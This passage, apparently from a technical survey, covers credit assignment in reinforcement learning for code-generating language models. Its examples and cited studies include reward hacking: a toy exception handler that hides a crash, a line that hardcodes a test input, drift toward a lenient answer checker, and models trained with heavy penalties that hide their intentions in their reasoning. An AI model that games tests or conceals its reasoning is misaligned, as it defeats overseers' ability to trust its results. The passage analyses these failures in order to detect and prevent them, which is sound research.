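| Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.26 → 12.54 | 10.96 → 22.81 | 12.11 → 17.68 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Base | 8.60 → 9.68 | 7.89 → 10.96 | 8.25 → 10.32 |

The average rose for every model, but two of the six individual scores fell. The largest gain, on LeetCode with the 4-billion-parameter model, amounts to 27 of 228 problems. Some of that gain may reflect an unusually weak baseline, since GRPO scored lower on LeetCode with the 4-billion-parameter model than with the 1.7-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, the averages rose by 3.1, 1.5 and 6.6 points.

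Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the scores respond to mistakes by having a model introduce one error into each of 304 correct steps in mathematics solutions. The average success rate of 32 new continuations fell from 74% to 17%, and SAEPO's score for the edited tokens fell too. Fixing 120 faulty steps raised both, though by less. The scores therefore carry some information about correctness, but there is no equivalent check for code.

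### When to estimate and when to read the error message

For locating a missing colon, the error message is better than resampling. It usually gives the right line without extra computation, while resampling would require generating dozens of programs to find the same line.

Estimation is more useful when the error message is missing, as in the silent version, or misleading, as in the crashing one. In the crashing version, few continuations would pass the tests once line 5 reads `last = n`, so the measured value would drop at the real mistake. Comparing execution traces can also find the mistake, but it requires a reference solution and a capable debugger model, while resampling requires only tests.

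Resampling requires a policy that sometimes succeeds. If every continuation fails, the estimated value is zero at every line, so the estimates can't distinguish good lines from faulty ones. TEMPO and SAEPO have the same limitation when a whole group fails. Error messages still provide information in these cases, and Hübotter and colleagues found that a model could learn from them before its first success.

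A training system could also use error messages for syntax errors and resampling only for programs that run but give a wrong answer. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, about 35% of programs failed this way, or five or six in a group of 16. A binary search that tests three points in each would narrow nine lines down to one or two. With eight continuations per point, the search would take about 134 extra programs for the group, instead of 1,032.

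## How local penalties can reward the wrong behaviour

Once a training system has identified which tokens to blame, it can either divide the program's existing advantage unevenly among them or add a new reward or penalty. Adding a reward or penalty changes the goal of training, so the policy may learn to do something other than pass the tests. Dividing the advantage does not change the goal, but it can still update the policy in the wrong direction.

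### Dividing the blame or adding to it

On the *CodeRL* scale, the crashing version of `best_window` gets −0.6 on each of its 90 tokens, or −54 in total. A system could emphasise line 7 without changing that total by tripling the weight of the line's ten tokens and lowering the weight of the other 80 to 0.75. Each token in line 7 would then get −1.8, and each of the rest −0.45. RLTF's line penalty instead brings the total to −81.

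*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) divides a program's advantage among its tokens using positive weights that average 1, so a failed program's total penalty doesn't depend on how suspicious its tokens look. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) instead adds a separate score for each token to the GRPO advantage. Two programs with the same test results can then have different totals, and training favours the one with the higher total.

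Dividing the advantage unevenly between choices changes their updates. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two choices that matter equally, each with even odds. With equal weights, the expected update to each is 1/8. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 change these updates to 3/16 and 1/16. Both choices still move in the right direction, but at different speeds.

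Local penalties can reward the wrong behaviour when a token's weight also depends on whether the program passed. *GEAR* (2026), a method for training agents, compares the policy with a better-informed teacher. It gives tokens on which they disagree less weight after a success and more after a failure.

Take the earlier toy case, in which the model names the running sum `total` or `window` and writes line 5 correctly or wrongly. Suppose the teacher has seen a solution that uses `window`, so it disagrees with `total`. The name `total` then gets a weight of ½ after a pass and 1½ after a failure, and line 5 takes up the difference:

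| Name | Line 5 | Advantage | Weights (name, line 5) | Update to the name | Update to line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | correct | +½ | ½, 1½ | +⅛ | +⅜ |
| `total` | wrong | −½ | 1½, ½ | −⅜ | +⅛ |
| `window` | correct | +½ | 1, 1 | −¼ | +¼ |
| `window` | wrong | −½ | 1, 1 | +¼ | +¼ |
| Average | | 0 | | −1/16 | +¼ |

The weights average 1 in every program, and line 5 improves as fast as before. But the updates to the name `total` no longer average out to zero. Training makes `total` steadily less probable, although it is just as good a name, and more samples don't correct this. If `total` had a weight of 1½ after both passes and failures, its updates would cancel again.

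An unreliable score can do much more damage when a system adds it to the training signal. Nguyen and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on mathematics using token scores based on the difference between its predictions after a helpful hint and after a misleading one. The model reached 64.2% on a competition test with GRPO alone, but only 24.2% to 33.9% with five ways of adding the scores, even though three of them never let a score reverse the sign of the ordinary advantage.

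The scores contained almost no information about correctness. A randomly chosen correct solution had a higher average score than an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In a separate experiment on biology questions, Qwen3-8B learned from a teacher that saw the right answer. The same measure was between 81% and 92% in that experiment, and accuracy rose by about 27 points. The two experiments differ in model, task and method, so they don't prove that the quality of the scores caused the difference in results. But comparing the scores of correct and incorrect solutions before training takes little compute.

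### Added rewards that cancel out

There is one way to add rewards for partial work without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start by giving each state, here a partly written program $s$, a score $\Phi(s)$ called its *potential*. When the program grows from $s$ to $s'$, the added reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

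The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, which suits short programs, the added reward is the change in the potential. The theorem shows that, for any potential, the best policy with these rewards is also the best policy without them. Any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless there are further assumptions about the task.

A three-line version of `best_window` shows why:

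```
1  def best_window(nums, k):
2      sums = [sum(nums[i:i + k]) for i in range(len(nums) - k + 1)]
3      return max(sums)
```

A faulty version leaves out the `+ 1` on line 2 and so misses the last window. With invented potentials, the added rewards are:

| Point in the program | Potential, correct version | Added reward | Potential, faulty version | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before line 1 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | – |
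| After line 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After line 2 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| After line 3 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | | −0.6 | | −0.6 |

The correct line 2 earns a reward and the faulty one a penalty, yet both programs end with the same total. Each potential along the way enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + (\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \Phi_3 - \Phi_0 = -\Phi_0.$$

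Every program for this problem starts from the same potential of 0.6, so only the tests separate them.

Potential-based reward shaping requires the finished program to have a potential of zero, however good it looks. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this rule is broken. One goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The totals are then 110 and 1,000, so the goal with no reward scores higher.

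Adding up line scores has no such guarantee, which is why padding raised the total. If these potentials were used as line scores, the correct version would get 1.5 and the faulty one 0.8. Four comments that each keep the potential at 0.2 would raise the faulty version's score to 1.6, above the correct one. If each line were instead scored by the change in potential, the same comments would add nothing.

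Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes an early case of the same mistake. Two researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

A bonus that a program can earn only once avoids this kind of accumulation, but it can still change which programs training reinforces, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out. Another remedy is to judge a solution by the score of its worst remaining step, which padding can't raise. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) identifies adding up step scores as a primary cause of gaming with process reward models, and reports that taking the minimum of the future scores reduces it substantially.

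The theorem also limits how much a potential can help. Since later rewards count towards earlier tokens, each line receives the test reward minus the potential just before that line. In the faulty version, line 2 receives −0.6 and line 3 receives −0.2. The potential therefore works like a baseline, which can reduce or add noise depending on its quality but doesn't change the goal. In GRPO, which compares only the totals, the rewards added by the potential would cancel completely.

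The guarantee no longer holds if the system credits each line only with its own added reward and ignores the rewards that follow, because a wrong potential then misdirects the update. Retraining the scoring model is less of a problem, because the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

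### Hiding a crash with an exception handler

The line penalty is not a difference of potentials, and neither is the *CodeRL* scale's smaller penalty for a wrong answer than for a crash. Both leave room for a program that scores better without being any closer to correct. The crashing version can take advantage of this with an exception handler:

```
def best_window(nums, k):
    try:
        n = len(nums)
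        total = sum(nums[:k])
        best = total
        last = n
        for i in range(last):
            total += nums[i + k] - nums[i]
            best = max(best, total)
        return best
    except IndexError:
        return 0
```

The loop still runs too far, but the function now returns 0 instead of crashing. For `[1, 2, 3, 9]` with `k = 2`, it should return 12.

| | Crashing version | With the handler |
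|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Runtime error | Wrong answer |
| Whole-program reward, per token | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Line penalty | −2.7 on each token of line 7 | None |
| Average per token | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The whole-program reward alone already favours the handler by 0.3 per token. The line penalty doubles that gap.

The incentive is strongest when no program passes. If three programs in a GRPO group crash and one has the handler, the rewards are −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.3. GRPO then gives the program with the handler an advantage of +1.73, as much as a lone correct program would get. If one of the crashing programs were correct instead, the program with the handler would fall below the group's mean and training would discourage it. Training therefore reinforces the handler mainly on hard problems, the ones graded rewards are meant to help with.

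Not every handler hides a bug. If the `try` block covered only line 7 and the handler did nothing, the loop would skip the reads beyond the end of the list, and the function would return the right answer.

A binary reward removes the incentive, since both versions get 0. A reward for the share of tests passed also gives them the same score, as long as both fail every test. If execution traces are compared, the handler might even help, because the program now counts as a wrong answer and the comparison can trace the error back to line 5.

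### Where the lost probability goes

A penalty makes one token less probable, and the other tokens at that position share what it loses. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* derives the rule for a simplified model that stores separate numbers for every prefix. Each possible token $v$ has a raw score $z_v$, which the model turns into a probability $\pi(v)$. If the model wrote token $y$, an update of strength $\lambda$ changes the scores by

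$$\Delta z_v = \lambda\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - \pi(v)\big),$$

where the bracket $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for all others. As *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) has it, $\lambda$ includes the learning rate and any token weight. When $\lambda$ is negative, the scores of the alternatives rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the likeliest alternative gains most.

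Consider the silent version just after `last = n - k`. The second minus sign is the bug, and suppose a method penalises exactly that token. The starting probabilities are invented:

| Next token | Result | Before | After a penalty of strength 1 | After a penalty of strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign | Silent bug | 60% | 44% | 17% |
| Plus sign | Crash | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| Line break | Correct | 10% | 12% | 13% |

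The penalty is in the right place, but most of the probability goes to `last = n - k + 1`, which crashes. Tripling the penalty barely raises the probability of the correct token, a line break. A single reward of strength 1 on that token would raise its probability from 10% to 31%, but the model can only receive this reward after writing the correct line.

Later updates can penalise the plus sign in turn, so the policy may still reach the right answer by elimination. A real network also uses the same parameters for many prefixes. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), which studies training on example answers, shows that this sharing can break the simple pattern.

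Some evidence suggests that strong local credit causes harm even when it pushes the model in the right direction. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored segments of mathematics solutions by resampling and added the scores to GRPO with different weights. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well with weights up to 1 as with GRPO alone, but ended 12.4 points lower with a weight of 5.

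In those heavily weighted runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the direction of the added signal still matched an independent estimate of the correct direction almost perfectly. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, so the policy spread its probability more widely. That fits the arithmetic above, but the added scores included both rewards and penalties, and Singh and colleagues did not test penalties separately.

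### A process reward that helped and then hurt

A controlled comparison in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, October 2026) shows an added reward going wrong during one training run. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, which takes the model dozens of turns of inspecting footage and running tools. They used 716 training tasks and tested the model on 81 tasks from films it had not trained on.

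The basic method was GRPO with a score for the finished edit. Two other versions added a process reward based on a judge model's rating of each turn. One kept the process reward's weight at 0.5 for all 50 updates, while the other gradually reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Overall score | Score on Fine Cut | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
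| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| + fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| + faded process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

The judge rewarded sensible habits such as looking at the footage and checking earlier decisions, which probably helped early on. Later, the model with the fixed reward kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before delivering an edit. Its score on choosing shots fell from 0.657 at the start to 0.482.

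Fading out the reward kept much of its early benefit and meant that only the finished edit counted in the last 20 updates. Nearly all of the resulting lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut, the longest task, in which the model adds sound and transitions. On the three shorter tasks, training with the faded reward averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training averaged 0.559. Fine Cut attempts also had the most even mix of good and bad turns, and a single reward shared by all turns should be least informative when the mix is even.

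Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the reward after seeing training go wrong with a fixed reward, and they report one trained model for each method. Someone with a new task would not know in advance when to start fading. The scores for finished edits also came partly from a judge model, whereas tests can usually determine the result for code without one.

### Signs in the training logs

The pass rate alone may not reveal these problems until late, but other measurements can:

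- *The added reward rises while the test reward stalls or falls.* In the video-editing study, the two parted after update 30.
- *Crashes turn into wrong answers.* If runtime errors fall, wrong answers rise by about as much and the pass rate stays flat, the policy may be hiding errors. Liu and colleagues saw fewer crashes and more wrong answers with RLTF, but there the pass rate rose too. Counting programs that catch an exception and return a constant would help to tell the two cases apart.
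- *Programs grow without improving.* The growth may be in comments, harmless statements or tool calls.
- *More attempts hit the limit on tokens or turns.*
- *The policy moves away from its starting point unusually fast.* In Singh and colleagues' heavily weighted runs, the usual measure of this distance was about 30 times as large as in the lightly weighted ones. The length of the answers differed by less than 1%, so a check on length would have missed the problem.
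- *The text looks like work but leads nowhere.* *Stop Summation* (2025) describes mathematics models that learned to think without solving the problem, because the reward model scored thinking steps highly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds meaningless repetition and very short steps to the list.

### When the tests accept a wrong program

All the methods for locating a fault depend on the tests to show that one exists. When the tests miss the silent bug in `best_window`, there is no failure to trace, and training reinforces the second minus sign along with the rest of the program.

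Labels for single lines have the same weakness. Suppose the tests include `[1, 2, 3, 9]` with `k = 2`, and the model writes

```
if nums == [1, 2, 3, 9]: return 12
```

A reward model trained on completions would learn to score this line as acceptable, since a program containing it can still pass every test. The model writing the code could also get the contents of the line from its input, since the usual MBPP prompt includes the tests and SDPO's feedback includes the expected output.

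Dai and colleagues argue that wrong code is unlikely to pass several tests, but that depends on the tests. In the 2025 work on PRLCoder, some damaged MBPP programs passed all three tests. This is evidence that weak tests can reward wrong code, but not that a policy learned to exploit them.

In mathematics, Singh and colleagues saw models drift towards what a lenient checker allowed. Their default checker looked for an answer in a marked box, but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. During training, the models gradually stopped using the box. A strict checker that accepted only boxed answers prevented this without lowering accuracy. The drift was fairly harmless, but the same process could favour a program that passes the tests by taking a shortcut.

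For `best_window`, the equivalent of the strict checker is a test whose best window comes last, such as `[1, 2, 3, 9]`, plus hidden tests whose answers the model can't copy.

Penalising signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning is riskier. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes research in which light penalties could improve performance, but models trained with heavy penalties learned to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking reasoning.

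## Assigning credit when the model makes several attempts

Many training systems let the model run its program, read the result and try again. The failed program and its error message are added to the text the model reads before its next attempt. Each attempt is called a *turn*. For an agent that works on a whole code repository, a turn is usually one tool call, such as a search, an edit or a test run, together with the reasoning before it.

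A turn is smaller than an episode and usually larger than a line. All the tokens in a turn normally share one advantage, so turn-level credit cannot distinguish a faulty line from the rest of the attempt. But an agent's edit may change only one line. If the agent replaces `last = n - k - 1` with `last = n - k`, crediting that turn is almost the same as crediting the line.

### Two attempts at `best_window`

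Suppose the model first writes the silent version, which passes one of two tests, and then the correct one. The share of tests passed goes from 0.5 to 1. In another rollout, the first attempt has the crashing bug and passes neither test, and the second is again correct. Four rules give the two attempts these credits:

| Rule | Silent bug, then correct | Crashing bug, then correct |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward to both attempts | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
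| Each attempt scored alone | 0.5 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Final reward to the first, improvement to the second | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Improvement to both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |

When a second attempt fixes a bug in the first, giving the final reward to both attempts also rewards the bug. If the model always repairs its mistakes, the reward does not discourage them. Scoring each attempt alone removes this problem but gives no credit for how the first attempt helped the second. For example, a first attempt that prints intermediate values might fail every test and still reveal the bug.

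Rewarding the first attempt for later improvement favours worse first attempts. The crashing version gets a reward of 1 and the silent one gets 0.5, so after subtracting the mean, their advantages are +0.25 and −0.25. A correct first attempt would get 0 because it leaves nothing to improve.

Rewarding the second attempt for its improvement over the first uses the first score as a baseline. That score is already fixed when the model starts the second attempt, so subtracting it can change the noise in that attempt's update but not the expected update. The first score cannot be a baseline for the first attempt, because that attempt's tokens determine it.

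### Rewarding only the final program

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) gives every attempt the final reward. The model has up to three attempts at a competition problem and sees error text from a few public tests. The reward is +1 if the final program passes both these and a set of private tests, and −1 if it fails any. Because the model never sees the private tests, it cannot earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the error text. In early experiments the model sometimes wrote invalid code in attempts before the last, so *RLEF* subtracts 0.2 for each such response.

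Attempts that share the same total reward can still have different advantages, because a critic predicts that reward before each attempt. If it predicts −0.4 before the first attempt and +0.2 before the second, and the second passes for a total reward of 1, their advantages are 1.4 and 0.8.

The researchers trained two Llama 3.1 models and tested them on the 165 test problems of CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. With up to three attempts, the models solved:

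| Training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| One attempt per problem | 10.9% | 32.9% |
| Up to three attempts, with error text | 16.0% | 40.1% |

Extra attempts alone did not produce the gain. When Gehring and colleagues trained the smaller model on three attempts without the error text, it solved only 10.9% of the problems. Self-distillation turns error text into a score for each token. In Gehring and colleagues' method, the text is only an input, and the model learns to use it because that helps more of its programs pass.

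The smaller model did worse when the critic made a separate prediction for every token instead of one per attempt. It solved 13.7% of the test problems instead of 16.0%, and 13.1% of a validation set instead of 17.2%. These gaps amount to only four or five problems each, but both are in the same direction.

Training on several attempts did not always improve the first one. When given three independent tries without feedback, the smaller model fell from 11.8% to 9.7% after training, while the larger one rose from 26.2% to 30.3%. The drop is consistent with the weak incentive to be right the first time, but it amounts to only three or four problems.

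### Passing credit back from later attempts

Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues (2025), in *MURPHY*, developed at Amazon, credit a failed attempt according to what follows it. In their main set-up, the model writes eight programs for a problem. Each one that fails goes back to the model with its error text, and the model writes eight revisions of it, for a total of up to 72 programs. GRPO then compares each program with the others written from the same prompt, using rewards adjusted in one of two ways:

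- *Maximum*: a failed program gets its own score or the best score among its revisions, whichever is higher.
- *Mean*: it gets the average of its own score and the mean score of its revisions, which the method can discount.

If the silent version scores 0.5 and its two revisions score 1 and 0.5, the maximum rule gives it 1 and the mean rule, without a discount, gives it 0.625.

Under the maximum rule, a failed program earns as much as a correct one if any of its revisions passes. With eight revisions, this would happen 57% of the time even if each had only a 10% chance of passing. A revision can also pass because the model discarded the first program and started again. If every failed program has at least one successful revision, all eight first attempts tie and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

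The maximum rule nevertheless did better in the experiments. With OLMo-2-7B and up to three attempts, it scored 52.2% on HumanEval against 41.9% for the mean rule, and 39.7% against 34.4% on MBPP. With Qwen3-1.7B, it led by about one point on each benchmark, which is within the variation between runs. Ekbote and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the signal when only a few revisions do well.

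*MURPHY* also compares its method with a version of GRPO that gives all the attempts in a sequence the final reward, and with another method for training on feedback. After three attempts, *MURPHY* beat the stronger of the two by up to 6.2 points, with the largest gains on OLMo-2-7B. First-attempt scores changed much less, and in one case fell by 1.3 points.

Generating the revisions means training requires more computation than ordinary GRPO. Leaving uninformative groups of revisions out of the update shortened each training step by 21% and lowered the score after three attempts by less than one point. It did not reduce the time spent generating and testing programs.

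### Paying the second attempt for its improvement

*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (Tian, Tang and Wu, October 2026) tested the third rule in the `best_window` table on a drawing task. The model sees an image and writes a program to reproduce it in TikZ, a language for drawing figures. After the program runs, the model sees the resulting picture or a short failure report, then writes a second version. Each version's score is its picture's visual similarity to the original image, or zero if it produces no picture.

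They started from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with GRPO and continued in two ways, each for 100 more iterations on the same 1,000 images. These are the results on 945 new images:

| Training | First attempts that render | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.90% | 0.471 |
| + ordinary GRPO, one attempt | 88.25% | 0.514 |
| + two attempts, separate credit | 92.70% | 0.538 |

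Training with separate credit scored 4.45 points higher than ordinary GRPO, or 42 more images, even though the test allowed only one attempt. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but each two-attempt rollout contains an extra generated program, and the software made 16 parameter updates per iteration, compared with one for ordinary GRPO. The gain could therefore come from the extra data or the extra updates rather than from the credit rule.

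A two-by-two comparison tests the rule more directly, because all four runs use two attempts:

| | Second attempt gets its improvement | Second attempt gets the final score |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt gets the final score | Completed all 125 iterations | Collapsed near iteration 26 |
| First attempt gets its own score | Broke down near iteration 82 | Collapsed near iteration 26 |

In both runs that collapsed early, the second attempts grew until they hit the token limit. Soon no program in a batch produced a picture, so all scores and advantages were zero and training stopped.

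Rewarding the second attempt for its final score or for its improvement over the first gives the same expected update, so the two methods should differ only in how noisy the updates are. With the final score, a second attempt that inherits a good drawing gets a high reward even if it changes nothing. Tian and colleagues recalculated the credits for 8,000 rollouts from the successful run and found that switching from improvement to the final score reversed the sign of 37% of the second attempts' advantages.

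The collapse may also depend on details of the software, which excluded programs that hit the token limit from the update and so never penalised them directly. The table reports only one run for each rule, which is reason for caution about the final-score rule but doesn't prove that it fails. Tian and colleagues also treat the instability as specific to their scoring method.

The second attempts contributed little. They repaired 14 of the 69 first programs that failed to render, and broke 13 that had worked. They tended to improve weak drawings and harm strong ones. Because repairs were so rare, the final score depended mostly on the first attempt. This may be why rewarding the first attempt with the final score did not lead the model to write careless first programs.

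### Finding the decisive step in a long run

An agent may take a hundred turns to fix a bug, and some systems give every turn the same reward. *CUA-SWE* (2026) covers agents that edit an application and operate it on screen. It gives every token in a run the same advantage and, by default, gives no reward for partial test progress.

Resampling after every turn would give better information but take too much compute. ProVer, from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), uses a judge model to decide where to resample. The judge compares a successful run with failed runs on the same task and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The system restores the state before and after that segment, and the current policy continues eight times from each point. If six continuations succeed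 from the later point and two from the earlier one, every token in the segment gets an extra advantage of 0.5.

The method never uses the judge's opinion as a reward, but its check still gives some useless segments a bonus, because it adds positive differences and ignores negative ones. If a segment made no difference and half of all continuations succeeded, the measured difference would still be positive about 40% of the time.

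*ProVer*'s tests were not on code. They covered household tasks in a text game, online shopping and answering questions with a search tool. These are the average scores with a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as *ProVer* | 59.8% |
| *ProVer* with random segments | 59.7% |
| *ProVer* with segments from the judge | 64.4% |

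The two controls suggest that the choice of segment matters, and that neither the extra rollouts nor the bonuses alone explain the gain. A larger judge from the same family did slightly worse, averaging 62.4%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, apply a similar idea to repository-level programming. Their system selects up to four turns per run, favouring turns where the policy was uncertain and turns that edited files. It restores the repository before each one, makes the policy choose a different action and lets it work to the end. The original turn's advantage is the original result minus the alternative result:

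- +1 if only the original run succeeded
- −1 if only the alternative succeeded
- 0 if both had the same result.

All other turns keep their GRPO advantage. A test with only one alternative is noisy, because chance in the later turns can decide either result.

With a 14-billion-parameter model, this method solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for GRPO trained on the same number of original runs. The replays made training take 71% longer, so Li and colleagues also gave GRPO the same total time. GRPO then solved 36.7%, or 25 fewer of the 500 problems than the replay method. In a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared when replaying took four times as long, so it depends on restoring repositories quickly.

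Another control used the same kind of replays to find better runs to train on. With the same amount of compute, GRPO scored 33.3%, training on the better runs scored 34.4%, and using the replays to assign credit scored 36.2%. The replays were therefore more useful for judging the original action than for finding a better one.

*A^2Agent* (2026) also compares alternative actions, but for the narrower task of finding the relevant code in a repository. It beat the best earlier open system by 1.58% on SWE-bench Verified, although the two systems differ in more than their credit rules.

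### Measuring progress inside a repository

Tests can also measure progress during a run. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs the task's tests in a second copy of the repository after each change, while the agent keeps working. This adds about two seconds to a run that takes several minutes. Each turn earns credit for finding or reading the files that matter, and for making failing tests pass without breaking others.

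An edit that fixes one of two failing tests gets 0.1 in credit. If it also breaks one of a hundred tests that used to pass, it gets about 0.08. The preceding turn gets 18% of the edit's credit, and earlier turns get less. The method adds these amounts to an advantage based on the final result, which lies between −1 and 1.

The credit for each turn starts from the change in potential, so reading the same file twice earns nothing extra and breaking a test cancels the reward for repairing it. The theorem about potential-based rewards does not fully apply, because the finished repository keeps its potential and earlier turns receive only part of the later changes. Even so, the method avoided the endless tool use seen in the video-editing agent. The agent trained with this method averaged 82 turns on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 114 for GRPO.

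Two studies from September 2026 compare turn-level signals with a final-only reward on this benchmark. They use different models and turn limits, so only differences within a column are meaningful:

| Signal added to the final result | Li and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 36.4% | 58.2% |
| Rules about tool use | – | 57.9% |
| Comparing actions taken from the same state | – | 58.4% |
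| A judge's scores against a checklist | 39.1% | 60.5% |
| Replaying alternative actions | 41.7% | – |
| Changes in tests and relevant files | – | 63.8% |

Rewarding correct tool use did not help, probably because a well-formed command can still be useless. Comparing actions taken from the same state helped little, because two runs rarely leave a repository in exactly the same condition. The judge's checklist added two to three points in both studies.

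*SWE-MILE* has the largest gain, but it also uses more information. It needs a list of the relevant files and uses the results of individual tests, while GRPO uses only whether the whole run succeeded. Removing the turn credits lowered the score from 63.8% to 59.4%, but this removed both the extra information and its assignment to particular turns. Cui and colleagues report no run that separates these effects by dividing the same credit equally among all turns. They also found that giving the turn credits too much weight lowered performance.

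Methods for retrying one program may not transfer to repositories. When Li and colleagues reran two of these methods with their own model, RLEF scored 33.5% and MURPHY scored 35.2%, both below GRPO.

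## Testing whether finer feedback improves correctness

Most gains reported so far have more than one possible cause. A method that places its penalty more precisely usually also uses more information than its baseline, and sometimes a larger total penalty or more computing time. Separating these causes requires several training runs that differ in only one respect.

### Changing one thing at a time

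All versions should start from the same model, train on the same problems and sample the same number of programs. If the finer method needs extra programs or time, the baseline should get the same budget for ordinary rollouts, as GRPO did in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. The best way to use a fixed budget is still unknown. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, found no paper that systematically compares many rollouts sharing one reward with fewer rollouts and more precise credit. Zhang guesses that precise credit becomes the better use of the budget as attempts get longer.

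The baseline also needs its own tuning. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* reports that its method, EGCA, needed a smaller learning rate to keep localised credit stable, but it reports no separate search for the best rate for GRPO, the baseline. If GRPO trained at the same low rate, it may have learned more slowly than it could have.

Stopping training too early can also make comparisons misleading. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of tasks and rewards. After one pass through the data, four of them had HumanEval scores ranging from 7.3% to 73.2%. They differed mostly because some had learned the required answer format sooner. From the fifth pass on, nearly all the code scores were similar.

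Now suppose a method has correctly traced the silent bug to line 5 of `best_window` and adds a second penalty as large as the whole-program one. Four training runs would show which part of this helps:

| Version | Penalty on each token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | −0.3 on all 90 | −27 |
| Larger penalty, spread evenly | −0.6 on all 90 | −54 |
| Larger penalty, random line | −0.3 on all 90, and a further −2.7 on the ten tokens of a random line | −54 |
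| Larger penalty, faulty line | −0.3 on all 90, and a further −2.7 on the ten tokens of line 5 | −54 |

Comparing the first and second rows measures the effect of a larger penalty. Comparing the second and third measures the effect of concentrating it on one line, and comparing the third and fourth measures the effect of placing it on the faulty line. The random line is line 5 one time in nine, so the last comparison slightly understates the value of the location. The RLTF experiments compared only the equivalents of the first and fourth rows.

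If the finer method reads an error message or a reference solution, the evenly spread version should also use it. Hübotter and colleagues did this for SDPO by averaging the token scores, which came from the error text, over the whole program.

### What to measure

The final score should come from problems outside the training set, with tests the model never saw, because scores on training problems can be misleadingly high. In one rerun, SDPO scored far lower on a separate test split than on its training problems.

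Measured gains can also be smaller under stricter tests. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards on individual tokens. Its score rose by 19.3 points on MBPP but by only 14.3 on MBPP+, which has many more tests per problem. The two sets don't contain exactly the same problems, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

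Splitting results by type of failure tests whether a method works for the reason its designers give. A line penalty should reduce crashes but not affect wrong answers, while a comparison of execution traces should mainly reduce wrong answers. Dou and colleagues counted compile errors separately but grouped crashes with wrong answers, so their figures can't show whether StepCoder turned one into the other.

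Splitting the results by program length is also useful, because the noise from a shared reward should grow with the number of uncertain choices. Dai and colleagues found this pattern with their process reward model, which helped only on answers longer than about 100 tokens. But every split makes the estimates less precise, and few benchmarks are large enough to split much.

### How noisy one score is

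If a benchmark is a sample from all the problems a model might face, a score of $p$ on $n$ problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 80% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of 3.1 points. EGCA's lead over GRPO there is also 3.1 points, or about five problems. On MBPP's 500 test problems, its lead is 1.5 points (seven or eight problems), and the standard error of one score is 2.1 points. If the two methods' scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of one score. That makes it 4.4 points on HumanEval and about 3 on MBPP, larger than EGCA's lead on either benchmark.

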